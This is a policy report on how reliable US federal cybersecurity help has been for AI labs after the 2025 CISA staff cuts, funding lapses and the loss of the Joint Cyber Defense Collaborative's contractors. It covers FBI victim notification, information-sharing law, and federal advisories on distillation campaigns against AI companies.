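# Reliability of US federal cyber assistance after the 2025 CISA cuts and program lapses

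## How voluntary federal cyber help works and why AI labs might need it

The United States government helps private companies defend themselves against hackers. Federal agencies send warnings, publish advice and coordinate the response to large attacks. This system is mostly voluntary, so companies generally choose whether to accept the help and whether to tell the government what they see on their networks. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), get federal help on largely the same terms. Foreign states have more reason to break into these labs than into most firms.

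Federal help became less dependable starting in 2025. The main civilian cyber agency lost about a third of its staff, its program for joint work with industry lost most of its contractors, and the law that protects companies when they share data about attacks lapsed twice. It is unclear how AI labs will respond. They could build their own defenses, accept closer and more binding ties to government in exchange for better help, do some of both, or carry on as before.

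### The agencies

Four federal bodies matter most to a company that fears a break-in. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defense agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), can offer free warnings, guidance and an automated feed of threat indicators. These indicators are technical data, such as malicious addresses or file fingerprints, that help recognize an attack. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, can pass on what it learns about foreign hackers. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can tell a company that someone has broken in, help it collect evidence and sometimes freeze or recover stolen money. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office of about 85 people, can bring other agencies together on a problem that a company raises, but it has little power to make them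 act. In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, Frazier (2026) traces this weakness to the law that created the office.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA's director and three other senior officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The NSA participates through its AI Security Center, which, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, is part of the NSA unit that already works with defense contractors. The partnerships "may" include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly experts attack AI systems, staff vetting, and better physical and cyber security for data centers. The help is optional for the government too, since it depends on funding from Congress and no company gains a legal right to it.

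### The path of a warning

A foreign intelligence service could break into an AI lab without the lab noticing. Many victims learn of an intrusion only when the FBI contacts them. The fullest public account of what happens inside the government before that contact is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, which covers about 20,000 records from November 2014 to December 2017. Some of its details are out of date, since the FBI was already replacing the tracking software that the auditors criticized. But the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) describes several of the same problems in 2023 and 2024.

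First, someone in government has to learn of the intrusion. The FBI may find it during an investigation, another agency may pick it up through foreign intelligence, or a private researcher may report it. CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative warns organizations that criminals are inside their networks and about to lock or steal their data. It can't send these warnings without tips, Romans wrote in *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic* as an official of the CISA program that receives the tips.

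This step can fail when the people whom partners trust leave. One CISA employee, David Stern, sent all of those ransomware warnings, more than 2,100 in 2024. The trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive reported that Stern resigned in December 2025 after DHS ordered him to take a job at the federal disaster agency in Boston or quit. CISA said that the program continued, and one person familiar with the matter said that several staffers were preparing to take over. Another said that Stern's relationships "won't be portable to someone new", and a third said that the private groups behind most of the tips were reconsidering how to deal with CISA. These three accounts are anonymous and date from the weeks around his departure, so they show alarm among partners but don't establish that warnings fell.

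Next, an FBI unit called CyWatch rates the severity of the case, and a manager at headquarters decides whether to notify the victim. For serious incidents, the agencies are supposed to hold a joint call within four hours to agree on who contacts the company and how. Much of this work is clerical. The Justice Department auditors found that 29 of the 31 field agents they interviewed did not use the type of request that would have flagged a notification for tracking, so six contractors searched the FBI's case files by hand every day for notifications that agents had misfiled. Even so, in one national security case, about two-thirds of the notifications that the auditors traced were missing from the tracking system. If an agency cannot see whom its partners have already called, it may call the same victim again or assume that another agency has made the call.

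The next step is declassification. Intelligence that the FBI gets from other agencies is almost always secret, and most company security teams have no clearance to read it, so officials have to write a "tear-line", a passage without the secrets that an agent can hand over. FBI agents told the auditors that a useful warning needs the affected network addresses, the dates, and something the company can search for in its own logs, but these details are often the secret ones.

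The other solution is to give company staff security clearances, but few get them for this purpose. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General counted 396 that DHS authorized for private partners in 2024, and 19 at the FBI, seven of which were still under background investigation. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators that year because it decided that the likely benefits didn't justify the technology and labor required. Even within government, the data can be out of date when it arrives. The Treasury Department's security team reported getting information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

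An agent from the nearest FBI field office now contacts the company, preferably in person. Of the 14 organizations that the Justice Department auditors consulted, seven had received at least one notification too late or with too little detail to do much about it. One company heard about an intrusion nine months after it happened, had trouble finding logs that old, and had to hire an outside firm. Most of the 14 still thought highly of the FBI. The sample is small and includes only organizations that the FBI reached. Notification can go much better, as CISA's ransomware warnings show. The training institute SANS described an operation that could reach a potential victim in less than an hour and had sent more than 4,300 notifications since late 2022.

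The FBI tells victims that it does not restore systems or data, so the company has to do the repairs. A lab with a strong security team can use a network address and a date to search its own records within hours, but a lab with a weaker team may have nobody who knows where to look.

Last, the government usually asks in return for activity logs and permission to watch the intruder at work. The company can refuse unless the FBI serves a subpoena or other legal process. What the company shares may help identify the attacker and warn the next victim, so a refusal makes the first step less effective for everyone else.

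Legal protection matters most at this stage. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share threat data by its rules, and it exempts the data from public disclosure requirements. Without these protections, companies may share less with the government and with each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that the law had "positively contributed" to sharing.

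Justice Department officials reported in the 2025 review that some companies still expect cooperation with law enforcement to bring regulatory or business trouble. The FBI says it does not seek information for regulatory purposes, but that assurance covers only its own intentions, and it shares data about cybercriminals with other agencies that need to know. Trust can also be lacking on the government's side. One agent told the earlier auditors that he avoided registering victims properly because registration triggered a standard letter about their legal rights, which he feared would discourage them from letting the FBI monitor their systems.

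The DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the number of users of CISA's automated indicator exchange had also fallen, by 65 percent since its peak in 2020. The number of indicators and defensive measures DHS received rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. That increase may overstate the health of the exchange, because the Commerce Department complained that many of the items lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant.

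### Why states attack AI labs, and what government can add

The most valuable thing to steal from an AI lab is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards and avoids most of the cost of making it. Research secrets come next, because a training method that took months of failed experiments to develop may fit on a few pages. Attackers could also use a lab to reach its customers, who send it confidential documents and code and increasingly let AI agents act inside their systems.

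Some evidence suggests that attackers see it this way. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike linked China to more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies, with AI a particular interest. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and counts only the ones it can see, so the figure is a better guide to the general pattern than to the exact share.

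A lab's security team sees its own network, while the government can read foreign communications, subpoena evidence, and conduct secret surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The government can also compare evidence from many victims, which can help it recognize an odd login at one company as part of a campaign against ten.

A warning that NSA, CISA and the FBI addressed to AI labs in September 2026 shows both the value and the limits of this help. It concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation has legitimate uses and does not copy the weights, but when done at scale against a lab's terms of use, it reproduces some of the model's capabilities without permission. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies that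 had drawn billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of this. They advised labs to watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter answers to suspected distillers, and share what they know with cloud providers and other labs.

In February, seven months before the federal advisory, Anthropic announced that it had uncovered campaigns against Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, three of the six companies in the advisory, according to AFP's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026). The agencies added the view across several labs and the judgment about Beijing, which no lab could easily supply for itself. They also made a mistake that a lab would notice. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly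 distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

### Four tests of reliability

A company deciding how far to build its defenses around federal help needs to know four things about it.

1. Is the help there when the company needs it? A correct warning that arrives after the intruder has left with the data fails this test.
2. Does it last? A lab can skip building a capability of its own only if it expects the federal one to exist next year, with staff, money and legal authority.
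3. Is it competent? For AI labs this means officials who understand how models are built, served and stolen, as well as how ordinary networks fail.
4. Can anyone use what the company shares against it? That could be a regulator, a plaintiff, a competitor, or an agency that is also negotiating a contract with the company.

The answers can differ for the same program. CISA's ransomware warnings were fast and, by most accounts, skilled, but they depended on one man keeping his job.

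*Voluntary help* is assistance that neither side is obliged to give or accept, such as the distillation advisory, which any lab was free to ignore. By contrast, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered companies to report serious incidents to CISA. The Congressional Research Service contrasts these occasional one-way reports with the continual exchange in all directions that the 2015 sharing law allows.

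A *binding partnership* is one that a company can't easily leave because of a contract, a law or a credible threat of penalty. A lab that sells its models to the military can end up in one. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to use contract clauses or other means to prevent companies from disabling or degrading an AI system that troops depend on, or from materially changing it without federal approval. *Self-reliance* is defense that labs build, buy or organize among themselves without depending on government. For example, Anthropic found the three distillation campaigns on its own.

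### Two fears

One fear is that labs without dependable help will lose their models to a foreign state. A lab cannot recall stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. The loss would have been avoidable if the government knew of the intrusion but its warning stalled for lack of a clearance or a caseworker.

The other is that labs that come to depend on government will hand it control of their technology. The NSA has the best intelligence to offer, and it also wants to see the most. In August, a senior NSA official said the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), though the testing program in question is voluntary. By December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described the agency's efforts as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

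NSPM-11 gives some grounds for both fears. The Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence, two of the officials who are to offer labs protection, must also terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year on certain grounds, including threat intelligence sharing. If a lab fell out with the Pentagon over how the military uses its model, it might therefore need an exception to keep receiving warnings under such a contract.

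## The staff cuts at CISA and the attempt to rebuild

CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees in October 2024, the start of fiscal year 2025, to about 2,340 by early 2026. Officials and reporters usually describe this 31 percent loss as a third of the staff. Most of these people left in the spring of 2025, before Congress had voted on any cut, and most accepted an offer to resign or retire early. In 2026 CISA began trying to hire some of them back or replace them, while the White House asked Congress to shrink the agency further.

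### Counting the departures

Published figures differ mainly because some count people on the payroll and others count positions in the budget, which can be vacant.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | about 3,400 | employees |
| May 2025 | 3,732 | positions in the White House's budget baseline |
| May 2025 | 2,649 | positions the White House requested for fiscal 2026 |
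| End of May 2025 | 2,540 | employees |
| Early 2026 | about 2,340 | employees |

The White House budget released at the end of May 2025 asked Congress to cut 1,083 positions at CISA. By then the agency had shrunk to about the requested size, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office*, and the payroll figure for May supports this.

Axios put the departures at roughly 1,000, although the payroll had fallen by only about 860. The former official who gave the estimate thought some of the 1,000 were probably contractors, who don't appear on the payroll. CISA also kept hiring until January 2025, which would offset some of the departures in the payroll count. Gooding (2026), in *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*, reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, was still using the 1,000 figure in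 a hearing that November.

Buyouts account for about three-quarters of the 1,000. Around 174 people had taken the first offer by late March 2025, and about 600 took a second in the next two months. Managers had little say in who left. An open offer appeals most to people who can easily find other work, and in cybersecurity those are often the people an agency most needs to keep. Jack Cable, a former CISA employee who now runs a security company, told lawmakers that the agency had "lost its very best".

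Layoffs played a smaller part in the cuts than early reports suggested. In April 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) described a plan to remove about 1,300 people, including contractors. So many employees then took buyouts that the agency considered dropping mass layoffs, though it did lay off members of its election security and diversity teams. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* reported that DHS began laying off about 176 more people, many or all of whom worked at CISA, during a government shutdown in October 2025. Because a layoff notice doesn't prove that someone left, the 176 should not simply be subtracted from the payroll figure.

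DHS also moved many CISA employees to other jobs that autumn, mostly at its immigration and border agencies. No total is public. Some employees resigned instead. David Stern, who ran the ransomware warnings, quit after DHS ordered him to Boston.

The 31 percent figure probably understates how much capacity CISA lost, because it doesn't count contractors. The agency cut contracts for threat hunting (the search for intruders that a network's alarms missed), and its program for joint work with industry lost most of its contractors.

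### Two funding lapses

CISA also had to send home most of its remaining staff twice in five months. During the shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, it planned to keep 889 of its 2,540 employees (35 percent) at work and send home the other 65 percent or so. Axios reported that 35 percent had gone home, apparently confusing the share kept at work with the share sent home. The legal protection for companies that share threat data lapsed at the same time.

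The next lapse affected only DHS. Congress could not agree on a budget for the department because Democrats wanted changes to immigration enforcement, and funding ran out on February 14, 2026. CISA planned to keep about 888 people at work, or 38 percent of its staff. That number had barely changed even though the agency had lost about 200 employees since May, which suggests that CISA regards roughly 890 people as the minimum for an emergency.

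It is unclear exactly when CISA's funding returned. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Releases $65 Billion Homeland Security Bill* (2026) called the gap a record for the department. The autumn shutdown lasted 43 days, so if the February lapse was longer, it ended no earlier than the last days of March. Congress eventually passed a bill funding DHS except for its immigration and border agencies, according to Maui Now's *Case votes against DHS spending bill* (2026). The legislative news site Legis1 dates the last of the year's DHS funding laws to around May 18, but CISA may have received its money earlier.

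The staffing plans also don't specify which services stopped. Federal law generally lets an agency without funding continue only work that protects life or property. Emergency response meets that standard most clearly, while security assessments, exercises and routine meetings with companies meet it much less clearly. An AI lab that reported a break-in during the February lapse would probably have reached someone at CISA, but that person would have been working without pay and with fewer than half of their usual colleagues.

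### What an AI lab would miss

Some of the lost work would have made little difference to an AI lab. Labs had no use for the election security team. The October layoffs also hit the Infrastructure Security division, which deals largely with physical threats to places such as chemical plants.

The ransomware warnings would have been the most useful, and they were also the clearest example of the risk of losing a single expert. The threat-hunting contracts mattered less directly because CISA's hunters work mainly on federal networks, though what they learn about an intruder's methods can go into warnings for everyone else.

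The October layoffs also hit the Stakeholder Engagement division, which manages CISA's relationships with companies and other outside groups. A lab with a strong security team may not need its advice, but it does need to know whom to call. An industry source told Axios (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*) that the cuts and the doubts about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The source also said that the remaining employees did not seem empowered to work with industry as they once had.

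The evidence of cuts is weaker for the National Risk Management Center, where analysts study how the failure of one system could spread to others. Two people familiar with the April 2025 plan expected significant cuts there, but that was a forecast. Few labs would deal with the center day to day. Its analysis would matter more if many hospitals, banks or agencies relied on the same AI provider and it went down.

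CISA also lost people who understood the labs' products. Lisa Einstein, its chief AI officer, resigned in February 2025, and more than a year later the agency had not replaced her. Two officials who had led Secure by Design, a campaign to get software makers to build security into their products from the start, left that spring. According to an internal memo from around the same time, virtually all of CISA's senior officials had left.

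### What the White House asked for and what Congress did

The White House proposed deep cuts two years in a row, and Congress resisted much of both. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for a reduction of about 16 or 17 percent, depending on the baseline. In June 2025 a House subcommittee backed a 4.6 percent cut instead, MeriTalk reported. The bill the House approved the following January would have given CISA $2.6 billion, according to *Homeland Security*, a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That was $268 million less than in 2025, a cut of about 9 percent, but $227 million more than the White House wanted. The bill included $20 million to fill critical posts.

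That bill then became part of the dispute over immigration enforcement, so its figures are those the House accepted in January and may differ from what became law in the spring. At the November hearing, Slotkin said the administration had cut $385 million from CISA's budget. That is well above the reduction in the House bill, but she may have been using a different baseline.

For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by as much as $707 million, or roughly a quarter. Axios reported that this would eliminate up to 766 full-time jobs. House Democrats put the loss at nearly 900 positions in a letter cited in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). The two figures may differ because one counts full-time jobs and the other counts budgeted positions.

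House Republicans' draft bill cut CISA by more than $250 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats (2026), a little over a third of the cut the White House proposed. The full committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 on June 11 and sent it to the full House (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act*, 2026). A committee vote does not settle the budget, so the White House's $707 million cut remains a proposal.

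For a company that depends on CISA, though, the order of events in 2025 matters more than the final budget. The administration cut the workforce to the size it wanted months before the fiscal year in question began. Congress can grant more money than a president requests, but that power did not stop experienced people from leaving, and money alone can't bring them back.

### The case for the cuts

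The administration mainly argued that CISA had strayed from its job. In October 2025 a DHS spokesperson said that under President Biden the agency had been "focused on censorship, branding and electioneering", and that the layoffs were part of getting it "back on mission". The complaint concerns CISA's work against false election claims, which many conservatives saw as an attempt to suppress their views.

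Trump also has a personal history with CISA. Chris Krebs, who led the agency during Trump's first term, called the 2020 election the most secure in American history, and Trump fired him. In 2025 Trump directed the Justice Department to investigate Krebs. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that when the president hears "CISA", he thinks of Krebs's claim about the election, not of protecting power plants or phone networks.

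The other argument was about waste. CISA officials said they were directing resources where they would have the most effect. In 2026 the agency withdrew from the RSA Conference, a large annual meeting of the security industry, citing "good stewardship of taxpayer dollars". The conference had just named Jen Easterly, CISA's director under Biden, as its chief executive.

Concern about censorship could justify closing the election and misinformation work, but it doesn't explain why the agency lost threat-hunting contracts or why DHS sent security staff to work on immigration. Waste is a poor explanation for the buyouts too, because an open offer removes essential people as readily as redundant ones. By June 2026 the administration itself was arguing for more staff. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be".

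The administration's defenders have a point about CISA's record before 2025. Some experts already doubted that the agency was doing much to secure critical infrastructure. Its automated exchange of threat indicators had been losing users since 2020, and it stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024. Restoring the old headcount would not fix either problem.

Democrats have criticized the cuts most openly. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan accused the administration of "starving" the agency of people, resources and leadership. Republicans have mostly shown their disagreement by giving CISA more money than the president requested. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, blamed the October layoffs on Democrats' refusal to pass a funding bill.

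Members of both parties also disagree with the administration about what CISA's mission includes. The bill that the Republican-led House approved in January would have had the agency restart its election security program, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency*.

### Did the service get worse?

The staff cuts probably weakened CISA's work, but the evidence is mostly testimony. In August 2026 a group of House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the effects of the cuts, writing that little was known about them. The office confirmed receiving the request and said it was deciding whether and when to take it on.

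Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, told Congress in January 2026 that over the previous year the agency had supported more than 4,000 victims of cyber incidents, assessed over 30,000 incidents, and joined partners in issuing 39 advisories. These figures strongly suggest that CISA was still functioning. But they can't show whether its work declined or improved without matching counts from 2024, and "supported" could mean anything from an email to weeks of help.

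Industry leaders and state and local officials told one senator about "reduced responsiveness and support" from CISA, Greig reported. A former senior official told Axios that "with hundreds of less people, we are undoubtedly doing less." Former officials may be inclined to see the worst, and several of the sources are anonymous. But Mullin and the agency's current acting director both say that CISA needs more people, and they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage.

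The ransomware warnings would offer a better test. Comparing the number of warnings in 2026 with the number in 2024, and measuring the time from each tip to its warning, would show whether the service survived Stern's departure. Even if the number held steady, CISA could be reaching a smaller share of victims because attacks had increased.

### The hiring drive

The reversal began with a change in leadership. DHS removed Gottumukkala in February 2026, after he reportedly failed a polygraph test and tried to oust the agency's chief information officer. Nick Andersen, who took over as acting director, soon told employees that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for its most important work. In late June, Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs.

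Smalley (2026) reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* that by September CISA had chosen about 250 people, who were waiting for security clearances. If all of them started and nobody else left, the payroll would rise from its early-2026 level to about 2,590. Filling 600 jobs would raise it from that same early-2026 level to about 2,940, about 460 fewer than in October 2024. Mullin's remark about being half-staffed, taken literally, would imply a target of almost 4,700 people, far more than the agency had before the cuts.

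The White House had proposed the $707 million cut only that spring, so anyone who left a good private-sector job for CISA would be joining an agency where the administration wanted to eliminate hundreds more posts. Private employers also tend to pay more, which made hiring difficult long before 2025.

Experienced people also kept leaving. In October Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's response to software vulnerabilities, announced that she was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Her announcement came as AI was making software flaws easier to find, and a month after Andersen had warned that infrastructure operators feared being overwhelmed by them, though a single departure is normal at any agency.

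CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director since Easterly left in January 2025. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, waited months for a vote and withdrew in April 2026. In November 2026, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data analytics company Palantir (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*).

LoSapio told senators that he would look for gaps left by the cuts and ask for more resources if he found a need, but that he did not "necessarily believe more money means more security". Matishak also reported in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (2026) that LoSapio denied that the Capitol came under attack on January 6, 2021.

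After those remarks, Democrat Ron Wyden and Republican Thom Tillis planned to place holds on the nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). A hold is a senator's objection to a quick floor vote, and it can use up scarce Senate time. The nomination expires on January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of the chamber, and Trump would then have to resubmit it.

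Andersen has support from both parties. Garbarino praised his "exceptional leadership", and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the same committee, credited him with bringing stability after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership". Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, reported that a 210-day limit on acting directors was about to end Andersen's tenure. Mark Montgomery, a cyber policy expert at a Washington think tank, thought that naming a nominee would pause the limit. If so, LoSapio's nomination lets Andersen stay for now, but some in the industry wonder whether LoSapio would keep him.

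### Can new hires replace what CISA lost?

New employees can restore some of what CISA lost fairly quickly. A trained analyst can staff a 24-hour operations center or review malicious code without knowing every company that sends in a report. John Zangardi, a former DHS technology chief, said the agency was "getting much better" under Andersen and that morale had partly recovered. Better morale may keep the remaining experts from leaving, and keeping them is more valuable than hiring the same number of beginners.

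Relationships take longer to rebuild. A researcher who finds evidence of a break-in at an AI lab may be taking a risk by reporting it to the government, and will want to know that the recipient will act fast and protect the source. Stern's successor can inherit his list of contacts, but each person on it has to decide again whether to call.

CISA's new hires may not have the expertise AI labs need. Andersen's hiring priorities in September were the operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions, and field staff in the regions. Some of the new cybersecurity staff may well understand AI systems, but CISA could fill all 250 posts and still lack a senior official who knows how a lab stores its model weights and whom to call there when someone tries to steal them.

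## The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and its AI work

From 2021, an AI lab looking for such a person at CISA would have started with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which the agency and companies jointly plan for and respond to attacks. The JCDC also received the tips behind David Stern's ransomware warnings. In 2024 it began rehearsing AI security incidents with AI companies, and in January 2025 CISA published a guide to reporting such incidents. Six months later the JCDC lost most of its contractors because DHS had not renewed a contract in time.

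### Who joined, and on what terms

CISA launched the JCDC in August 2021 under new powers from Congress. By May 2024 it had 321 partner organizations and direct representation from 12 infrastructure sectors, according to *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024), a report by the agency's outside advisers, the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Verizon were members. Government participants included the NSA, the FBI, the Justice Department and the military's Cyber Command.

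Membership was voluntary and had no effect on a company's chances of winning federal contracts. According to its *JCDC FAQs*, CISA expected members to contribute information as well as receive it, and to send people who analyze threats or respond to incidents, since the JCDC was not meant for policy debates.

Much of the contact ran through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Some channels stayed open for a whole industry, while CISA set up others for a single problem and closed them afterward. Most joint efforts involved no more than 20 organizations. CISA chose them for their expertise and kept the groups small so that members could trust each other. A lab could therefore belong to the JCDC and still be left out of the joint effort on a given attack.

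Members labeled shared information with color codes from the Traffic Light Protocol, which defines how widely recipients may pass it on. CISA said it would also work out with each company who could see that company's information.

### How a joint response worked

The JCDC's first big emergency came in December 2021, four months after its launch, when researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of programs. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Cyber Operational Collaboration Is Key for the “Next Log4j” Response*, the JCDC arranged a call for that Saturday afternoon, on which competing security companies shared what they were seeing with each other and the government. In FCW's *CISA's public-private cyber defense group helped speed Log4j mitigation, experts say* (2022), a threat intelligence official at Palo Alto Networks credited the JCDC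 with faster responses across industries. The two accounts are not independent, because both come from Palo Alto Networks, one of the program's first partners.

In July 2023, attackers were exploiting a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler products, which many organizations use to manage network traffic and remote access. Security companies in the collaborative, such as Mandiant and GreyNoise, told CISA what the attackers did once inside and how to detect them. CISA combined these reports and passed them to federal, state and foreign governments. Other members then added technical details, which CISA used to update its public advisory.

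Victims could also get help through the JCDC. When hackers broke into the network of Albania's national cyber agency in 2022, the agency gave the JCDC samples of the malware and permission to share them. Member companies examined the samples and sent back their findings. The JCDC also put Albania in touch with Twitter and Discord, which removed content the intruders had posted. An AI lab with an unfamiliar intruder in its network would want similar analysis from several companies at once, including some it has never hired.

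CISA chose the Citrix and Albanian cases for its *JCDC Success Stories*. It gives no figures for how much time the JCDC saved or how many break-ins it prevented. Between emergencies, the JCDC also wrote plans and guides, including one on responding to attacks on water systems.

### Complaints before 2025

The JCDC was already struggling in some ways before the cuts, though prominent partners were still praising it in January 2023. Amit Yoran, who ran the security company Tenable, told Mitchell that it was moving at "startup speed, not government speed" (*JCDC partners say CISA's flagship info-sharing initiative is providing a model*, 2023).

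In February 2024, several unnamed participants told Politico that the JCDC was mismanaged, was slow to act on tips and had too few technical experts. Federal IT officials called it promising but still in an "infantile state", according to OODA Loop's *Under Fire, CISA’s JCDC Continues Astride with 2024 Priorities*. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that overlapping government efforts could confuse participants and slow information sharing (Livesay, 2024, *Institute for Security and Technology offers steps to enhance CISA collaboration hub*).

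Some outside experts had also begun to doubt that CISA would stand by them. The CTI-League, a group of volunteer security researchers, mostly protected hospitals from hackers, but its work on disinformation made it a target of House hearings and many harassing messages. Its members said CISA offered no support. Silas Cutler, an analyst who took part in the JCDC independently, told Politico in *Washington recruited private hackers for help* that CISA's silence gave him "a lot of hesitation" about working with the agency.

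The advisory committee reached a milder verdict in June 2024. People who briefed it consistently praised the JCDC, especially for the near-real-time exchange of intelligence about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the committee recommended that the program spend less time on policy and explain who could join and how to stay a member. It also recommended a roster of each partner's strengths, which suggests that after nearly three years and with more than 300 partners, the JCDC still needed a better way to find the right company for a problem.

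The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria* reported that Easterly, then CISA's director, conceded that the government had not always added value in its dealings with members. That October she accepted all three recommendations. In her *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024*, she promised clear membership criteria within 60 days and described work on a database of members' skills.

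A fair baseline is that, by late 2024, the program had helped in several large emergencies, had handled everyday tips less reliably, and had just agreed to fix some of its problems.

### The AI exercises and the playbook

The JCDC's AI work began with two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a hypothetical attack without touching real systems. In June 2024, more than 50 specialists from government and industry, including some from Microsoft and OpenAI, spent four hours on a simulated incident involving an AI system. The second, in September, dealt with an AI incident in the financial sector. About 150 people took part in the two exercises.

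According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to learn what companies would need to share when an incident did not look like an ordinary break-in. For example, an attacker who corrupts a model's training data may leave no malicious file to fingerprint. Easterly had also named the September exercise as the next test of how well the JCDC could bring the right partners together, which the advisory committee wanted the program to practice at least twice a year.

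CISA published the resulting AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on January 14, 2025, six days before the change of administration. It is for companies that build AI systems and for those that only use them.

In the playbook, CISA encourages companies to share information about suspicious activity and new attack methods even when they have not suffered an incident. After an incident, or when a company finds a flaw, CISA asks for a fuller report on what happened, how the company found out, which AI system was affected, what technical traces the attacker left and what harm resulted. The company should also state how widely CISA may share the report.

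CISA says it will analyze what it receives and compare it with other information. It may then alert other agencies and companies, coordinate a response or publish advice. For instance, if two labs reported logins from the same unusual address, CISA could tell both that they were probably facing the same attacker, without either having to contact a competitor.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes information sharing under the playbook as voluntary, and the playbook creates no new legal duties. A lab need not report a theft of its model weights unless another law requires it to. CISA has no deadline for answering a report and does not have to convene anyone. The playbook describes what a good exchange would look like, but the exchange depends on whether CISA has the staff to run it.

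### How the JCDC lost its contractors

The JCDC had a small federal staff, and employees of the consulting and technology firm ICF did much of the daily work, such as writing memos, setting up meetings and keeping CISA in touch with more than 100 other federal agencies. Its partnerships team had only a few federal employees to manage all those relationships, one person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive.

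This work was a large part of the service, though it sounds clerical. A call like the one after Log4Shell happens only if someone knows which companies to invite, has current phone numbers for them and can get the NSA and the FBI to join. Contractors also let an agency grow faster than federal hiring allows, but the whole arrangement can end the day a contract expires.

That risk rose sharply in 2025. Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, required almost every contract in the $65 billion department to have her office's approval. CISA asked for a one-year extension of the ICF contract, but the request joined a queue that reportedly held more than a thousand others. The contract expired on July 25 with the request still pending.

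By Monday the JCDC had gone from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10. CISA could use emergency funds to keep those 10 for two weeks at a time, but only until the fiscal year ended on September 30. Three anonymous sources provided these details, and two of them separately described the loss of more than 100 contractors.

CISA spokesperson Marci McCarthy said the agency was reviewing its contracts to match them to its core mission and eliminate waste. She said CISA was "taking steps to avoid any operational impact", but the agency declined to say what the steps were. The lapse looks much more like a missed deadline than a deliberate cut, because CISA itself had asked for another year of the ICF work, though some of that work may have been dispensable.

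Five days before the ICF contract ended, a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also had to stop analyzing data from CISA's network sensors because its own agreement was still awaiting signatures, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CISA said the sensor program remained fully operational.

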